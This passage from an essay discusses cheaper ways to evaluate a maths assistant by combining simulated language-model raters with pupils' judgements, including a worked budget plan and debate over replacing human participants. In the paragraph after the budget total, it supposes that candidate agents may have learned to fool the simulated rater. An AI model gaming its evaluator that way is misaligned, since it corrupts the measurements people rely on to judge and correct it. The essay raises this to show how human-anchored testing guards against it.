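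Sargent and colleagues also prove that, when people's choices vary, a team can estimate a pair of models' win rate with the usual precision only if the chance of human judgement for that pair doesn't fall towards zero. Even real votes can leave a lot of uncertainty. On Arena's maths leaderboard in October 2026, the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Spending $3,000

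Suppose the company has 40 candidate versions of its maths assistant and $3,000 to find out whether any of them beats the current version. A human comparison costs $0.50, as in the earlier estimate. Assume a simulated comparison costs a tenth of a cent and the simulated rater's choices have a correlation of 0.5 with pupils' choices. If the company spent the whole budget on human comparisons and divided them evenly among the candidates, each would get 150 comparisons and a margin of error of 8 percentage points, which is too wide to detect a modest improvement.

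It could do this instead:

1. **Set aside a test.** Before the agents start work, reserve 44,000 questions that neither they nor the rater will see.
2. **Screen with the simulator.** Have the rater compare all 40 candidates with the current version on 5,000 other questions each, which costs $200. Keep the three highest-scoring candidates, plus the one whose explanations look least like anything in the rater's training data. The rater's score is least trustworthy for that one, so it would be a mistake to reject it on the score alone.
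3. **Send the close calls to people.** Have pupils compare each of the four with the current version on 380 of the screening questions, for $760. With the correction, the margin of error is 4.4 points instead of 5.0. Choose the candidate with the best corrected result.
4. **Run the final test.** Compare that candidate with the current version on the reserved questions. Pupils judge a random 4,000 for $2,000, and the rater judges all 44,000 for $44.

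The total is $3,004. In the final test, the rater makes the 4,000 human judgements as informative as about 5,200, which raises the chance of detecting a true win rate of 52% from 72% to 82%. This correction is worth about $590 of human judgements. Screening contributes more, because it lets people concentrate on four candidates instead of 40.

The final test remains valid even if the agents have been optimising against the same rater, because it uses pupils' results to measure the rater's error on the winning candidate. If the agents have learned to fool the rater, its correlation with pupils will probably fall. The best weight then falls too, so the company saves less, but its answer is still unbiased.

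The company shouldn't reuse the test questions to choose between later versions. It also has to estimate the correction again for each version because, as Dorner and colleagues point out, a judge's bias can differ greatly from one model to another. It should do the same when the rater changes, or when the assistant reaches a new country or age group. About 300 new comparisons are enough to estimate the rater's average error to within 5 points, so a quick recheck costs about $150.

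### Whether people lose their say

Some researchers object to replacing participants even if the simulation is accurate. A review led by William Agnew at Carnegie Mellon University, described in Scientific American, covered 13 papers and reports and three commercial products that replace participants with language models or propose to. The usual arguments for doing so are speed, lower cost, less risk to participants and greater diversity. The review concludes that replacing people conflicts with central values of research with participants, such as representing, including and understanding them.

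Better testing can address the part of this objection that is about accuracy. Eleanor Drage, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, describes these models' output as "1,000 people rolled up into one". Accuracy matters most in studies of vulnerable people. Simulating someone at risk of suicide avoids exposing a real person to a distressing experiment, but a wrong answer could affect the treatment real people later receive.

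The rest of the objection would apply even to a perfect simulator. A pupil in a study can refuse to answer, complain that both explanations are patronising, or ask why the school is using an assistant at all. A simulator that perfectly predicts which of two explanations pupils prefer gives them no chance to do any of this. Prediction-powered inference doesn't help, because it only estimates the answers to questions the team has already chosen.

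The best reply is that simulation can direct scarce human time to where it is most useful. Andrew Hundt, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon, accepts that simulated answers might be useful for preliminary testing if researchers set them aside once the real study begins. Human rating as companies practise it also gives people little say, since a pupil who earns 50 cents for choosing between two explanations has very little influence over what the company builds. If the company uses a simulator for the obvious comparisons, it can then spend an hour talking to pupils who found both explanations useless.

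I find this reply convincing only if the company spends the saved time and money on people. It could just as easily keep the savings and talk to fewer pupils than before. The allocation rule won't prevent that. It can also neglect small groups, because it gives them only as much weight as the team assigns. A team that wants pupils learning in a second language to count has to reserve part of the human budget for them before the simulator shows where labels would be most efficient. It also has to ask them both which answer they prefer and what the assistant should be doing.
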